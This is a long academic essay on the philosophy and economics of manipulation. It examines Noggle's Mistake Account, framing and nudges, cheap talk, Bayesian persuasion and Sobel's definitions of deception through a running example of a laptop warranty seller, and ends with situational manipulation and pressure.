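Philosophers call acting against one's own better judgement akrasia, or weakness of will. Noggle used the idea in 1996 to explain temptation, with the example of Satan reminding the fasting Christ that he could turn stones into bread. A tempter tries to give someone a desire stronger than her desire to do what she thinks best.

Noggle's 2025 book extends this explanation to pressure. Some manipulators trick people and others pressure them, and it is puzzling that both count as manipulation. Joel Rudinow, in one of the earliest philosophical papers on the subject, simply listed the two as alternatives, saying that manipulators use deception or play on a supposed weakness. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Noggle's Mistake Account holds that both work by inducing a mistake. People who are tricked have a faulty belief or some other faulty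 mental state, while people who are pressured choose akratically, as when Ana knows that the warranty is a bad buy but buys it anyway. Michael Cholbi suggests that this may happen because people's resistance to temptation wears down, leading them to form intentions that do not reflect their considered values.

However, people who give in to pressure may be choosing sensibly. Suppose that by now Ana would pay 50 to get out of the shop. If declining the warranty means more pressure, it costs her 60 in expected repairs and 50 in further unpleasantness, which together exceed the warranty's price. Given what the seller has put her through, she is right to buy it. The patient who took the drug to stay on good terms with his doctor may have reasoned the same way, and so may parents who buy a phone to have a quiet house.

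Noggle could answer that these people overrate the discomfort of holding out. That is probably true of many of them, but unlikely to be true of all. He could also say that when someone gives in sensibly, the pressure has changed her options, as a price cut or a threat would, without interfering with how she chooses among them. But then the Mistake Account would leave out much of the nagging and emotional blackmail it was meant to explain. Noggle's own Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry leaves open whether the claim about akrasia is convincing.

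The account also holds that manipulation is bad because mistakes are bad. Someone who discovers that a friend has manipulated her usually feels violated, but she would not feel violated if she had made the same mistake on her own.

Cohen argues that a person can be manipulated without making any mistake. In his example, Gabby is indifferent between options A and D, and Daphne badly wants her to choose D. Daphne persuades her, with reasonable arguments, to choose B. From B it seems sensible to go on to C, and from C to D. Gabby never reasons badly and ends up with an option she was happy with from the start, but Cohen thinks Daphne has manipulated her. In another example, a beggar waits until a father has taken his children into an expensive chocolate shop before asking him for money. The father gives, in line with his own values.

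The beggar is the easier case for Noggle. The beggar gets the father to notice a contrast that the father himself considers important, and one could call that good timing. Daphne's case is harder. If she manipulates Gabby, we cannot locate the interference at any step, so what bothers us must be the hidden plan. Cohen also argues that inducing mistakes is not sufficient for manipulation. In the example, two people on a failed date fill the silence with careless arguments, and each goes home with some badly supported beliefs. The example counts for less against Noggle's 1996 account, which requires an attempt to lead someone astray, because neither person attempts this.

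### The same claim, true or false

If a quarter of these laptops really do fail and the seller tells Ana so, her calculation is the same as when he lied.

The same is true of weight. If losing 600 would leave Ana unable to pay her rent, and she had not thought of this, a frightening story that makes her count the loss double may help her see what is at stake. The model shows where an influence enters her decision, but we need a norm from outside the model to decide whether the seller has informed or manipulated her. One such norm is that beliefs should be true, and another is that fear should be in proportion to the danger.

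Besides a norm of truth, we need norms for what is relevant and what a fact supports, because a true statement can still mislead. The seller might say, truthfully, that a quarter of the laptops brought in for repair last month were Ana's model. That sounds alarming, but if her model makes up half of his sales, it is more reliable than average. Noggle concedes that nobody has a general procedure for deciding what is relevant, and that reasonable people disagree about whether a situation calls for anger or only annoyance.

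Decision theory's own norm is consistency. Ana violates it if she gives in to the seller's persistence and chooses what she really ranks lower, if her probabilities do not add up, or if she believes the seller more readily than her own opinion of him justifies. How far a wary customer should discount his word is a question for game theory. But if she has good reason to trust him and he lies, she is still consistent. If we used only this norm, we would therefore condemn some pressure but overlook successful lies.

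### Whose norm?

If the norm must come from outside the model, we need to know whose it is. Noggle considers an objective standard and the target's own view of what is ideal for her, but chooses the influencer's view of what is ideal for the target.

He objects to using the target's view as the standard because the influencer may not know what it is. But there is also a problem when the influencer does know. Suppose Ana believes that electronics bought while Mercury is in retrograde tend to break. The seller thinks this is nonsense, but he mentions the date to frighten her into buying the warranty. He has pointed out a relevant fact by Ana's standards but led her astray by his own, and it is hard to see this as anything but manipulation.

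Noggle gives two reasons for preferring the influencer's view. The first is that manipulation then resembles lying. A person who asserts what she does not believe is lying even if the statement turns out to be true, and this gives the right result for a seller whose invented failure rate happens to be correct. The second is that it makes little sense to prohibit people from doing something if they cannot tell whether they are doing it, and an influencer knows what he thinks is true or appropriate even when he does not know what really is.

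Noggle accepts that this choice has a drawback. It implies that a sincere racist who stirs up racial fear is not manipulating his audience, because he wants them to feel the fear he thinks the situation calls for. Noggle adds that the sincere racist may be worse than one who only pretends. Likewise, a child who sulks because he believes his wishes matter more than other people's is selfish but not manipulative.

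These results are tolerable where we have another word for the fault, such as "racist" or "selfish". They are harder to accept in a case from *Manipulation and Influence* (Dunstan 2023), a thesis that develops Noggle's view. A television preacher warns that the world will soon end and sells emergency rations and shelters on the same programme. She has done this for ten years and is now quite wealthy. On Noggle's norm, whether she is manipulating her viewers depends on whether she believes what she preaches, although they buy the same rations for the same bad reasons either way.

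Jason Hanna and the legal scholar Cass Sunstein prefer an objective standard, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy. On their view, the preacher can be manipulating people whatever she believes. But suppose the laptop's manufacturer invented the 25% failure rate and the seller repeats it in good faith. He wants Ana to buy the laptop, and she does so because of the false belief he gives her. An objective standard seems to make him a manipulator, even though the manufacturer is only using him.

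It would be more accurate to say that the manufacturer manipulated Ana through a seller who did not manipulate her. This suggests that there are two questions here. One is whether the seller acted manipulatively, which Noggle set out to analyse and which depends on the seller's own view of what he was doing. The other is whether Ana was led astray, which depends on the facts about laptops. Barnhill's definitions may reflect this ambiguity. Her workshop draft refers to the manipulator's ideals, but her 2014 definition does not specify whose ideals it means, and she has suggested that ordinary usage is inconsistent on the point.

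Another seller might say "a quarter of these fail" because it sounds about right, without knowing or caring whether it is. He does not think the figure is false, so he is not trying to lead Ana away from the truth as he sees it. Dunstan would extend the account to cover him, using Harry Frankfurt's term "bullshit" for this kind of talk. Marcia Baron similarly says that a manipulator may merely be reckless about how he gets people to do what he wants. Both still judge the influencer by his state of mind, but do not require him to aim at a fault.

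### Changing what Ana wants

Suppose that the seller, who has so far left Ana's basic desires alone, instead gives her a new one. Over several visits, he gets her to want cover for everything she owns, for its own sake, and having it for this laptop is worth 50 to her. Declining now means an expected loss of 110, made up of 60 in repairs and 50 in lost cover, so she buys. Her beliefs are true, her weights match her desires, and she chooses what she thinks best. Decision theory takes ultimate desires (desires for things for their own sake) as given, so there is nothing wrong with her decision by its standards. Yet the economist John Kenneth Galbraith complained of roughly this when he called advertising "the manipulation of consumer desire".

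A defender of the account could reply that most of the desires sellers try to influence are not ultimate. In one of Noggle's cases, an advertiser creates the impression that owning a certain car makes a person youthful and sexy. The viewer wants the car because he believes this, so the fault is in his belief. If Ana wants cover only because she expects it to stop her worrying, and it won't, we can criticise her desire in the same way. This reply applies to much of advertising, but not to ultimate desires.

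Noggle proposes the norm that desires should match beliefs about reasons. The students of the psychologist B. F. Skinner supposedly paid attention to him only when he stepped towards the door, until he was lecturing from the hallway. They violated this norm by giving him a desire to move without any belief that he had reason to. A therapist might also use conditioning to make a patient willing to ride in lifts that she already believes are safe. Noggle counts this as therapy because it brings her desires into line with her beliefs.

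However, an influencer can satisfy this norm by changing desires and beliefs together. The psychologists who brainwashed Beth for her dean could have given her both a tireless scholar's desires and the belief that she has most reason to live that way. If the dean sincerely thinks she should live that way, then by his own norm he has improved her. Brainwashing her still seems manipulative, so whether an influence is manipulative cannot depend only on the direction in which it moves someone.

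Cohen makes a related objection about therapy. In Freudian psychoanalysis, the therapist covertly gets the patient to transfer to him the feelings she once had for a parent, to uncover what she is hiding. Cohen thinks this is plainly manipulative, even if it brings the patient closer to her own ideals.

Another reply is to ask whether Ana would keep her new desire if she reflected on how she came to have it. This test allows for Sarah Buss's point that people often use manipulation to cultivate romantic love. Someone who learns that her husband's early charm was partly calculated may still be glad that she fell in love with him. But the brainwashed Beth would probably be glad too, since the psychologists have given her the values she judges by. We could ask instead whether the old Beth would have approved, but a good education that changes what a student cares about might also fail that test.

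Finally, we could go beyond decision theory and say that some ends are not worth having. But we might then see manipulation wherever people want things that we don't. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Sarah Skwire makes this criticism of the economists George Akerlof and Robert Shiller. She thinks that they call some selling practices manipulative because they find the customers' choices irrational, and that this shows contempt for poorer people's decisions. Barnhill's condition about self-interest does not entirely avoid the problem, because what is in Ana's interest depends partly on what she wants. The account therefore works best for ordinary manipulators, who mostly work with the basic desires people already have.

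### The surgeon's wording

Sunstein and the economist Richard Thaler use "nudge" for a subtle, non-coercive influence that someone deliberately introduces to get people to make better choices. A surgeon who thinks his patient should have an operation might nudge her by saying that 90% of patients survive it rather than that 10% die.

The two statements give her the same probability, so on the standard theory the choice of wording should make no difference. Suppose that, compared with having no operation, a successful one is worth 10 to her and death would cost her 80. The operation then has an expected utility of

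0.9 × 10 − 0.1 × 80 = 1

and she should just about have it. Now suppose that hearing "10% die" makes her count death a quarter more heavily, as a loss of 100. The result is

0.9 × 10 − 0.1 × 100 = −1

and she declines. The wording has changed the weight, much as the seller's frightening stories did.

It is less clear which wording distorts her decision. The mortality rate frightened her too much if 80 is the right figure, but the survival rate made her too comfortable if she would settle on 100 after careful thought. Noggle's test, in later work that Cohen quotes, is whether the influencer is trying to improve or degrade the target's decision-making. A surgeon who has often seen patients panic at mortality rates would pass if he talked about survival to keep this patient's fear in proportion, but would fail if he did so to fill his operating list.

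Many surgeons will have a firm view about the operation but no view about how heavily a particular patient should weigh the risk of death. Such a surgeon may assume that any wording that leads the patient to the right choice must have improved the patient's decision-making. If this assumption is enough to pass Noggle's test, almost every well-meant nudge will pass.

One can reply to the defence that some framing is unavoidable with the example of the crowded subway car, where unavoidable bumping did not excuse a deliberate shove. But the defence does raise a difficulty for the idea that framing shifts a patient's weights. We can say what Ana would have done if the seller had kept quiet. A surgeon who needs a patient's consent cannot keep quiet about the risk, and the patient may have had no settled view of it before he spoke, so there may have been no original weight for his wording to shift.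 He can still give her both figures and time to think. He has to mention one first, but the order does no harm if she would make the same choice under either wording. If her choice keeps changing with the wording, she has not yet decided how much the risk matters to her, and a surgeon who then picks the wording that gets her consent is deciding that for her.

Low-stakes nudges are harder to criticise. In Thaler and Sunstein's best-known example, a cafeteria manager puts the healthier food at eye level. Noggle considers this manipulative because a salad's position on the shelf is irrelevant to whether one should eat it. Cohen replies that taking what is in front of you is a sensible habit when you have only a few minutes for lunch. He seems right about lunch, but his argument does not apply to surgery, where the patient has good reason to stop and think.

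Under Sunstein's working definition, influence is manipulative to the extent that it does not "sufficiently engage or appeal to" people's capacity for reflection. How much reflection is sufficient can vary with the choice, since choosing a salad requires less than deciding whether to have an operation. Cohen objects that what counts as sufficient then depends on prevailing custom, so the definition itself no longer supplies the standard.

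Even a nudge that only provides information can lead people to give a consideration too much weight. Nutrition labels, for example, may lead people to choose food for health rather than taste. This corrects an oversight if health deserves that much attention, but distorts the choice if it doesn't, even though every figure on the labels is true.

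## When the target reasons about the influencer

A seller who lies to Ana about a bad batch of laptops raises her estimate of the failure rate only if she believes him. If she realises that he would recommend the warranty with any laptop, she ignores him, but a naive buyer who hears the same lie buys the warranty.

The philosopher Jon Elster, in *Ulysses and the Sirens*, distinguishes parametric from strategic rationality. A parametrically rational person takes her surroundings as given, as in a decision problem, while a strategically rational person allows for other people's reasoning, as in a game. The naive buyer can be perfectly rational in the parametric sense. She treats the salesman's claim that "a quarter of these fail" like a thermometer reading and calculates correctly from it. Her error is to overlook that he is on commission and so has a reason to say what will make her buy.

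### What a wary buyer can learn from a seller's word

Suppose the shop sells two kinds of laptop that look alike. A quarter are fragile and fail 25% of the time, so their expected repair bill is 150. The rest are sturdy and fail 5% of the time, for an expected bill of 30. The average bill is still 60, and the warranty still costs 100. Ana should buy the warranty for a fragile laptop and decline it for a sturdy one. The seller knows which kind each laptop is, but Ana does not.

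Economists call his advice cheap talk, because he loses nothing by giving it and she cannot check it. If some sentence, such as "this one is fragile", persuaded wary buyers to buy a warranty, the seller would say it about every laptop. Buyers who understood his position would realise this, still think the chance of a fragile laptop was one in four, and decline. So in equilibrium nothing he says can sell a warranty to a wary buyer.

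Naive buyers take a warranty with every laptop. They save 50 on average when the laptop is fragile and lose 70 when it is sturdy, so their average loss is

¾ × 70 − ¼ × 50 = 40

Wary buyers avoid this loss, but they cannot use what the seller knows even when he tells the truth. If they could trust him, their expected cost would fall from 60 to 47.50. He would gain too, because he could sell them warranties for the fragile quarter of his stock, whereas now he sells them none.

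Most advisers share some of their clients' interests, so some information gets through. Crawford and Sobel (1982) showed in *Strategic Information Transmission* that a better-informed speaker in this position reports, in effect, only which of several ranges the truth lies in. Kono and Kandori (2021) later corrected errors in the proof that such equilibria exist, but the theorem still holds. Suppose the shop sells cover in any amount up to 1,000, and the best amount for Ana is equally likely to be anywhere in that range. The seller wants her to have 100 more than is best for her, and both mind a shortfall as much as an equal excess. If she believed exact figures, he would add 100 to each.

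He can, however, credibly say "low" when the right amount is below 300 and "high" when it is above. Ana responds by buying the middle of the range he indicates, which is 150 or 650. If the right amount is exactly 300, the seller wants her to buy 400, which is equally far from both. Below 300 he therefore prefers 150, and above it he prefers 650, so he gains nothing by exaggerating. If he wanted her to buy at least 250 too much, even this rough distinction would not be credible.

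Other arrangements can make the seller's statements informative. Kartik's *Strategic Communication with Lying Costs* contrasts cheap talk with models in which speakers can withhold information but cannot lie. If the seller could prove that a laptop was fragile by showing its factory record, he would do so every time, so Ana could infer from his silence that a laptop was sturdy. If he could lie but would lose more by lying, through fines or guilt, than he earned in commission, he would call only the fragile laptops fragile, and she could believe him.

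### A test that the seller designs

The seller can do even better by committing to a test that is less accurate than it could be. In *Bayesian Persuasion*, Kamenica and Gentzkow (2011) found that someone can often profitably influence a rational listener even when she knows that he chose what to show her for his own benefit. This holds if he commits in advance to how he will produce the information and cannot distort the result.

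Their example is a prosecutor facing a judge who convicts when guilt is at least as likely as innocence. The judge knows that 30% of defendants are guilty. If an investigation always established the truth, she would convict 30%. The prosecutor instead orders one that incriminates every guilty defendant and three in seven of the innocent. The judge now convicts 60% of defendants, although she knows how he designed the investigation.

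The warranty seller can do the same with a diagnostic test. He publishes how it works, runs it in front of each customer and cannot alter the result. Take 84 laptops, 21 fragile and 63 sturdy.

He begins by working out how sure Ana must be before she will buy. If *q* is the probability that her laptop is fragile, her expected repair bill is

150*q* + 30(1 − *q*) = 30 + 120*q*

which reaches 100 when *q* is 7/12. The test should flag all 21 fragile laptops, because missing one would lose a sale and make the flags less convincing. He then adds as many sturdy laptops as he can while keeping the flagged group 7/12 fragile. Since 21 is 7/12 of 36, he can add 15, or 5/21 of the sturdy ones. By Bayes's rule, the probability that a flagged laptop is fragile is

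(¼ × 1) / (¼ × 1 + ¾ × 5/21) = 7/12

If Ana buys when she is indifferent, she buys after a flag. (If indifference isn't enough, he can flag 14 sturdy laptops instead of 15, which raises her expected bill to 102.) Every unflagged laptop is sturdy, so she declines the warranty when there is no flag. He sells warranties on 36 of every 84 laptops, or 3/7, compared with 1/4 if the test were exact.

No other test would sell more. A rational person's beliefs after a test must average to what she believed before it, and Ana began at 1/4. If a share *s* of laptops leaves her belief at 7/12 or above, *s* × 7/12 is at most 1/4, so *s* is at most 3/7. Kamenica and Gentzkow prove that this averaging rule is the only limit the listener's rationality places on what the persuader can make her believe.

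| How Ana learns about the laptop | Share of laptops sold with a warranty | Ana's expected cost |
|---|---|---|
| She learns nothing | None | 60 |
| The seller's word, and she is naive | All | 100 |
| The seller's word, and she is wary | None | 60 |
| The seller's test | 3/7 | 60 |
| Full disclosure | 1/4 | 47.50 |

Ana gains nothing from the seller's test. If she isn't flagged, she declines, as she would have anyway. If she is flagged, she pays 100 for cover that, on her evidence, is worth exactly 100. Her expected cost is 3/7 × 100 + 4/7 × 30 = 60, the same as with no information. Full disclosure would save her 12.50, because under the seller's test 15 customers in 84 pay 100 to avoid an expected bill of 30.

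The test works only because the seller cannot override it. In an experimental design from Frechette (2017), a sender announces a rule for what to reveal and may then get a chance to revise the message secretly, so the announced rule applies only with some probability. If the warranty seller could revise his message, he would flag every laptop. Even if he announced an exact test, Ana would ignore the flags once the test applied less than 16/21 (about 76%) of the time, because too many of the flagged laptops would be sturdy.

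Binding arrangements of roughly this kind are common. Kamenica and Gentzkow mention clinical trials that researchers must register before enrolling patients, schools that adopt coarse grading scales, and software companies that offer limited trial versions. They also suggest that a car salesman might admit that a model is wrong for certain buyers, so that the rest become just willing enough to buy it.

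Kamenica and Gentzkow call the listener's situation "effectively nonstrategic". Once the test is in place, Ana only has to solve a decision problem, so parametric rationality is enough. Strategic rationality could still help her before then. If she could bind herself to buy only after an exact test, the seller would have to provide one or sell her nothing, and her expected cost would fall to 47.50. But a single customer would find it hard to make such a refusal believable, because once the seller flags 14 sturdy laptops instead of 15, turning down the warranty on a flagged laptop costs her 2. A consumer organisation might be able to make the refusal believable, or a regulator could change the rules.

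### Has he manipulated her?

DellaVigna and Gentzkow's *Persuasion* describes a long dispute between writers such as Galbraith, who thought powerful interests easily manipulate consumers and citizens, and writers such as the economist George Stigler, who saw even self-interested communication as useful information. The seller's test fits neither view well, because it informs Ana accurately but all the benefit goes to the seller.

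After a flag, Ana believes exactly what her evidence supports, weighs the possible loss properly and acts on her own judgement. Yet the seller has settled in advance how often she will buy. If manipulation works by inducing a mistake, as Noggle holds, either the seller has not manipulated Ana or we have not yet found the mistake.

There is a good case that the seller has not manipulated Ana. *A Deliberate BIAT Logic for Modeling Manipulations* (Leturc and Bonnet, 2020) defines manipulation as deliberately making someone an instrument while concealing this from her, and the seller conceals neither his method nor his motive. Nobody would accuse a shop with no test of manipulating its customers, so it would be odd if giving them some accurate information made him a manipulator. Of the 84 customers, 69 leave closer to the truth than they arrived. If Ana has a complaint, it may be only that he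 drove a hard bargain, keeping the value of the information for himself as he might have done by charging a high price.

Part of this defence depends on Ana deciding alone. A rational person who chooses for herself cannot expect to lose by receiving free information, but a group can. *Persuading Voters* (Alonso and Câmara 2016) shows that a politician who controls what voters learn can leave all of them worse off.

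Suppose three housemates vote on a joint repair plan. Exactly one of their laptops is fragile, and none of them knows whose. The plan would gain the fragile laptop's owner 30 and cost each of the others 24, so each housemate expects to lose 6, and all three would vote against it. The seller tests the laptops and truthfully names one of the two sturdy ones, chosen by coin toss. The other two housemates then each have an even chance of owning the fragile laptop, so each expects to gain 3, and they outvote the third. The plan passes every time, and each housemate loses 6 on average, although nobody has lied or reasoned badly.

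The case for calling the seller a manipulator is clearer if we make him a surgeon who earns a fee for each operation and deliberately blurs his scanner, so that it shows a shadow in 15 of every 63 healthy patients. He explains this in a leaflet. Patients whose scans show a shadow are right, on their evidence, to have the operation, but the leaflet hardly excuses him.

One explanation is that surgeons owe their patients the best information they can reasonably get, while a shopkeeper may owe his customers less. But a lazy surgeon who never replaces a poor scanner also fails in that duty, without steering anyone. The surgeon who blurs his scanner chooses its errors for the decisions they will produce. So does the warranty seller, who cannot tell which customers will pay 100 to avoid a bill of 30 but has arranged for there to be 15 of them in every 84.

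Ana makes no mistake in these 15 purchases, and any fault lies in how the seller chose what she would know. A defender of the mistake account could call the purchases mistakes, but by that standard someone who takes an umbrella because the forecast gives a 60% chance of rain makes a mistake whenever it stays dry. On Gorin's definition, a manipulator's influence deliberately fails to track reasons, which also places the fault in the seller's choice. Renzo's point about turning a person's responsiveness to reasons against her applies to some extent, since the test would be useless on a customer who ignored evidence. But Ana had no access to this evidence before the seller tested anything, so it is less clear that he interfered with her efforts to respond to it.

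### Lies that deceive nobody

Joel Sobel later proposed definitions that separate what a speaker says from its effect on the listener. *Lying and Deception in Games* (Sobel 2020) defines a lie as a message whose accepted meaning the speaker believes to be false, regardless of his intent or anyone's response. A message is deceptive if he could have sent another that would have left the listener's beliefs closer to the truth, and damaging if he could have sent another that would have led her to a better decision.

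Sobel makes "closer to the truth" precise by comparing the listener's beliefs after the actual message *m* with her beliefs after some alternative *n*. The message *m* is deceptive if

beliefs after *m* = *p* × (beliefs after *n*) + (1 − *p*) × *r*

where *p* is less than 1, *n* leaves the truth some probability, and *r* is a set of beliefs that gives it none. In other words, *m* leaves her with the beliefs she would have had after *n*, mixed with something false.

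On these definitions, a seller who calls every laptop fragile lies about three-quarters of them. He deceives and damages naive buyers, but he does not deceive wary buyers, because their beliefs would be the same whatever he said. Sobel's example is inflated letters of recommendation, which are lies but not deceptive if their readers expect the exaggeration and discount it. Once readers do this, an accurate letter about a good student may lead them to underrate her.

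Sobel's definition also allows a speaker to deceive someone who reasons perfectly. Suppose the seller attaches the flags by hand after looking at each laptop, and Ana knows he flags every fragile one and 5/21 of the sturdy ones. When he flags a sturdy laptop, she thinks it is fragile with probability 7/12, whereas without the flag she would have known it was sturdy. By Sobel's definition, he has deceived her, and he has caused her to overpay. She knew this would sometimes happen, but she could not have responded better. Many philosophers would deny that he deceived her, because they define deception as requiring a false belief, and Ana believes only that the laptop is probably fragile.

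The definition does not apply directly to the automatic test, because nobody attaches a flag while knowing that the laptop is sturdy. We could extend the definition by comparing the seller's test with the exact test he might have chosen. The extended definition would count his choice of test as deceptive, but it would also count a school as deceptive for choosing to report letter grades when it could report marks.

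Sobel compares his account with guidelines from the US Federal Trade Commission, under which a practice is deceptive only if it misleads a reasonable consumer in a way that matters to her. He points out that a reasonable consumer might be one who believes what people tell her or one who works out their incentives. The shop's sales talk misleads only the first, so applying the guidelines to it requires deciding how wary a reasonable consumer has to be.

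### Signals among animals

Biologists have had a similar argument about animals. In 1978 Richard Dawkins and John Krebs attacked the view that animal signals evolved to share information. They argued that a signal evolves because it gets another animal to do something that benefits the signaller, and compared signalling to advertising. An anglerfish, for instance, dangles a lure that looks like food and eats the smaller fish that approach it.

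The standard reply is that receivers evolve too. If responding to a signal harms them more than it helps them on average, natural selection favours the animals that ignore it, and the signal stops working. Krebs and Dawkins themselves moved towards this position in 1984, describing an arms race between manipulators and receivers who get better at reading them. John Maynard Smith and David Harper later included in their definition of a signal that it works because the receiver's response has also evolved.

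The reply implies only that responding to signals benefits the receiver on average, not that the signals are honest. Suppose that a small fish gains 1 from eating a real worm and loses 100 from biting a lure. Biting at wriggling things then benefits the fish on average as long as fewer than one in 101 is a lure. Anglerfish can exploit this if they are rare enough. The warranty seller's test works in much the same way. The sturdy laptops it flags correspond to the lures, and he has it flag as many of them as he can while Ana still trusts the flags.

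However, the fish does not reason about the anglerfish. Elster argues that strategic behaviour is a specifically human capacity that natural selection only partly reproduces, since each small change spreads or disappears depending on its immediate effect on reproduction. He also warns social scientists against borrowing explanations from biology. The warning applies here because populations of fish adapt over many generations, whereas Ana buys a laptop every few years. If it never breaks, she may not find out whether it was sturdy or she was lucky. She is unlikely to learn from experience which sellers to ignore, so she has to work this out by reasoning.

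### Customers who do not work it out

In a later review, Kamenica (2019) limits Bayesian persuasion to people who understand how the information was generated and respond to it rationally. Many customers will not read how the seller's test works. If they assume that a flag always means a fragile laptop, the seller would like to flag every laptop.

Attentive customers may protect inattentive ones. As long as the seller's test flags no more than 36 of the 84 laptops, everyone buys after a flag. If it flags more, the attentive customers stop buying, so he might as well flag all 84 and sell only to the inattentive. That is more profitable only if the inattentive make up more than 3/7 of his customers. Below that share, he flags only 36, and the inattentive pay no more on average than the attentive do. If he can tell the two groups apart, he can offer each a different test, and the protection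 disappears.

A customer who knows the seller's incentives can also misjudge him if she is wrong about what he knows. Sobel describes a model by Kristóf Madarász in which the listener can pay to check a claim but tends to assume that the speaker knows her private information. In Ana's case, that information would be how much trouble it is for her to get a second opinion. If checking is fairly easy, she may think that the seller knows this and would not dare to lie, and so check too seldom. If checking is very hard, she may suppose that he is taking advantage of this, and distrust him more than he deserves. In both cases she is reasoning strategically but overestimates what the seller knows.

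### A story for facts she already knows

So far the seller has controlled what Ana learns about her laptop. In *Using Models to Persuade*, Schwartzstein and Sunderam (2021) study people who persuade by offering an interpretation of facts the listener already knows. They assume that the listener finds an interpretation more convincing the better it explains those facts, given what she believed beforehand.

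Suppose that the fan in Ana's laptop hums. In fact one laptop in five hums, and humming has nothing to do with quality. The seller tells her that 80% of fragile laptops hum but only 10% of sturdy ones do. On his story, the chance that a laptop would hum was

¼ × 0.8 + ¾ × 0.1 = 0.275

which is higher than the true figure of 0.2. His false story therefore fits the hum better than the truth does. If she accepts it for this reason, the probability that her laptop is fragile rises to 0.2/0.275, or 73%. Her expected repair bill becomes about 117, and she buys the warranty.

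Schwartzstein and Sunderam show that such a persuader faces a trade-off, because stories that fit the facts better change beliefs less. If 60% of all laptops hummed, a story that fitted as well as the truth would have to make humming at least 60% likely. Ana's probability of having a fragile laptop could then be at most 0.25/0.6, or about 42%, and she would decline. The seller has the most room to mislead her when the fact is surprising under the true explanation.

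Hearing from a rival may not help Ana. To beat the seller's story, a rival needs one that fits better, and "they all hum" fits perfectly. Ana would then return to her original estimate of one in four. That is the right answer here, but she would also ignore the humming if it really were a warning sign. Schwartzstein and Sunderam find that competition tends to neutralise the data in this way.

Their online appendix divides the effect on the listener into what she gains by moving from her original interpretation to the true one, and what she then gains or loses by moving from the true one to the persuader's. Ana already believed, correctly, that the hum meant nothing, so she gains nothing from the first step. The second step costs her 40, because she pays 100 to avoid a true expected bill of 60.

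In *Tailored Stories*, Aina considers a persuader who supplies interpretations before knowing what the listener will observe. Suppose that a third of fans are silent, a third hum and a third rattle, and that the type of fan is again unrelated to quality. Ana is taking her laptop home to try it, and the seller gives her three stories, one for each type of fan. According to each story, all fragile laptops have that type of fan, while 5 in 21 sturdy laptops have it and 8 in 21 have each of the other two types.

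The chance of a hum is 3/7 under the story about humming, 1/3 in truth, and 2/7 under each of the other stories. If the fan hums, Ana accepts the story about humming because it fits best, concludes that her laptop is fragile with probability 7/12, and buys the warranty. The same happens if the fan rattles or is silent, so the seller makes a sale every time. With his test, his chance of a sale was at most 3/7, because Ana's beliefs had to average out to one in four. Now they do not, because she chooses her interpretation after hearing the fan.

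Stories like these take some effort to invent. *When and Why is Persuasion Hard?* (2024) notes that relatively few models of persuasion account for the effort of producing messages, and proposes measuring it by the computation required. The seller needs little effort because he can reuse the same three stories with every customer.

The mistake account covers this kind of influence because Ana makes a mistake. She judges a story only by how well it fits what she has heard, and does not consider that the seller chose it to sell warranties. If she had asked what he would say about a silent fan, she would have found that he had a story for that too.

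## Changing the situation, and the limits of fair play

The seller who had a story ready for every fan changed what Ana believed about her laptop. People can also get others to act by changing the options they face, without changing how they think. Noggle quotes an example from a 1978 paper by Joel Rudinow. A man called Smith asks a psychiatric clinic for a bed after a fight with his wife. The admitting officer refuses because the clinic is overburdened. Smith says he will climb the water tower and make such a scene that she will have to admit him. Half an hour later he is back with policemen, who report that they talked him down and suggest the clinic keep him overnight, and the admitting officer lets him in.

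Smith has tricked the policemen into thinking that he might kill himself, but not the admitting officer, whom he told about his plan in advance. In the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy version of the story, she is a psychiatrist, and her hospital's rules require her to admit him when the police request it. Given those rules, she decides correctly and for a good reason. It still seems natural to say that Smith manipulated her. But it is hard to find a mistake that she made, as Noggle's Mistake Account requires, or a reason that she failed to respond to, as Renzo's account requires.

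Noggle calls what Smith did to the policemen psychological manipulation, and what he did to the psychiatrist situational manipulation. He compares them to a trick and a trap. A trick gets someone to choose one option while the others stay open, whereas a trap removes options. Traps often need tricks to work, as Smith's did. But if Smith had found an honest way to trigger the hospital's rule, the psychiatrist would have been just as stuck.

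### Telling pressure from an offer

Ana still expects a repair bill of 60, and the warranty still costs 100. If the seller cuts the warranty's price to 50, she should buy it. Suppose instead that the price stays at 100, but the shop lets customers return a laptop within a month, a right worth 50 to Ana. The seller tells her she will lose this right unless she buys the warranty. Declining now costs her 60 + 50 = 110, so again she should buy it.

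Her reasoning is equally good in both cases, but the price cut leaves her 10 better off than she was before, while the threat to the return right leaves her 40 worse off. This suggests a simple test, on which an influencer makes an offer if he improves on what the target already had and applies pressure if he takes something away.

The test depends on what Ana already had. Suppose a shop across the road has never accepted returns, but now announces that customers who buy the warranty may return their laptops. Ana's choice there is the same as at the first shop: she can pay 100 and be able to return the laptop, or expect to pay 60 and not be able to. Yet this looks like an offer, and it leaves her 10 better off. The costs are identical at the two shops, so we can't tell from them which seller is pressing her.

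We need to know whether she already had the right to return the laptop. If the law gives her that right, or she has already paid on the understanding that she could return it, the seller is charging her to keep a right she already has. If returns were only the shop's custom and she hasn't bought anything yet, he is changing his terms, which sellers are allowed to do.

Patricia Greenspan thinks that manipulated people object to unfair terms of exchange, "something on the order of price-fixing". She holds that when someone openly restricts another person's options, fairness depends on what the options are and on whether the one restricting them has the authority to set them. A seller, for example, has authority over his prices but not over his customers' legal rights. So we need a view of what people owe one another before we can tell pressure from an offer.

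### The pressure account

The doctor who lets her patient see that a refusal will upset her has also made refusing unpleasant. Faden, Beauchamp and King, Feinberg, and Kligman and Culver all treat at least some manipulation as pressure of this kind, which penalizes an option without making it unthinkable. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry points out that most of these writers do not think all manipulation works this way. They are better read as holding that non-coercive pressure is sufficient for manipulation.

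Not all pressure short of coercion seems manipulative. Few people would call a union manipulative for threatening to strike, or a father for allowing no television until the homework is done. Kligman and Culver's narrower description requires the influencer to exploit weak points in the target's motivation. Rudinow similarly counts pressure as manipulation only if the influencer aims it at a supposed weakness that would leave the target unable to resist.

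A patient's awe of his doctor looks like a weakness of that sort, but Ana's wish to be able to return a laptop doesn't, since almost any customer would pay something for that. So on Rudinow's view, the seller who threatens her right to return it may be cheating her without manipulating her. His own example is harder to fit to this view, because the psychiatrist's only weakness is that she follows her hospital's rules.

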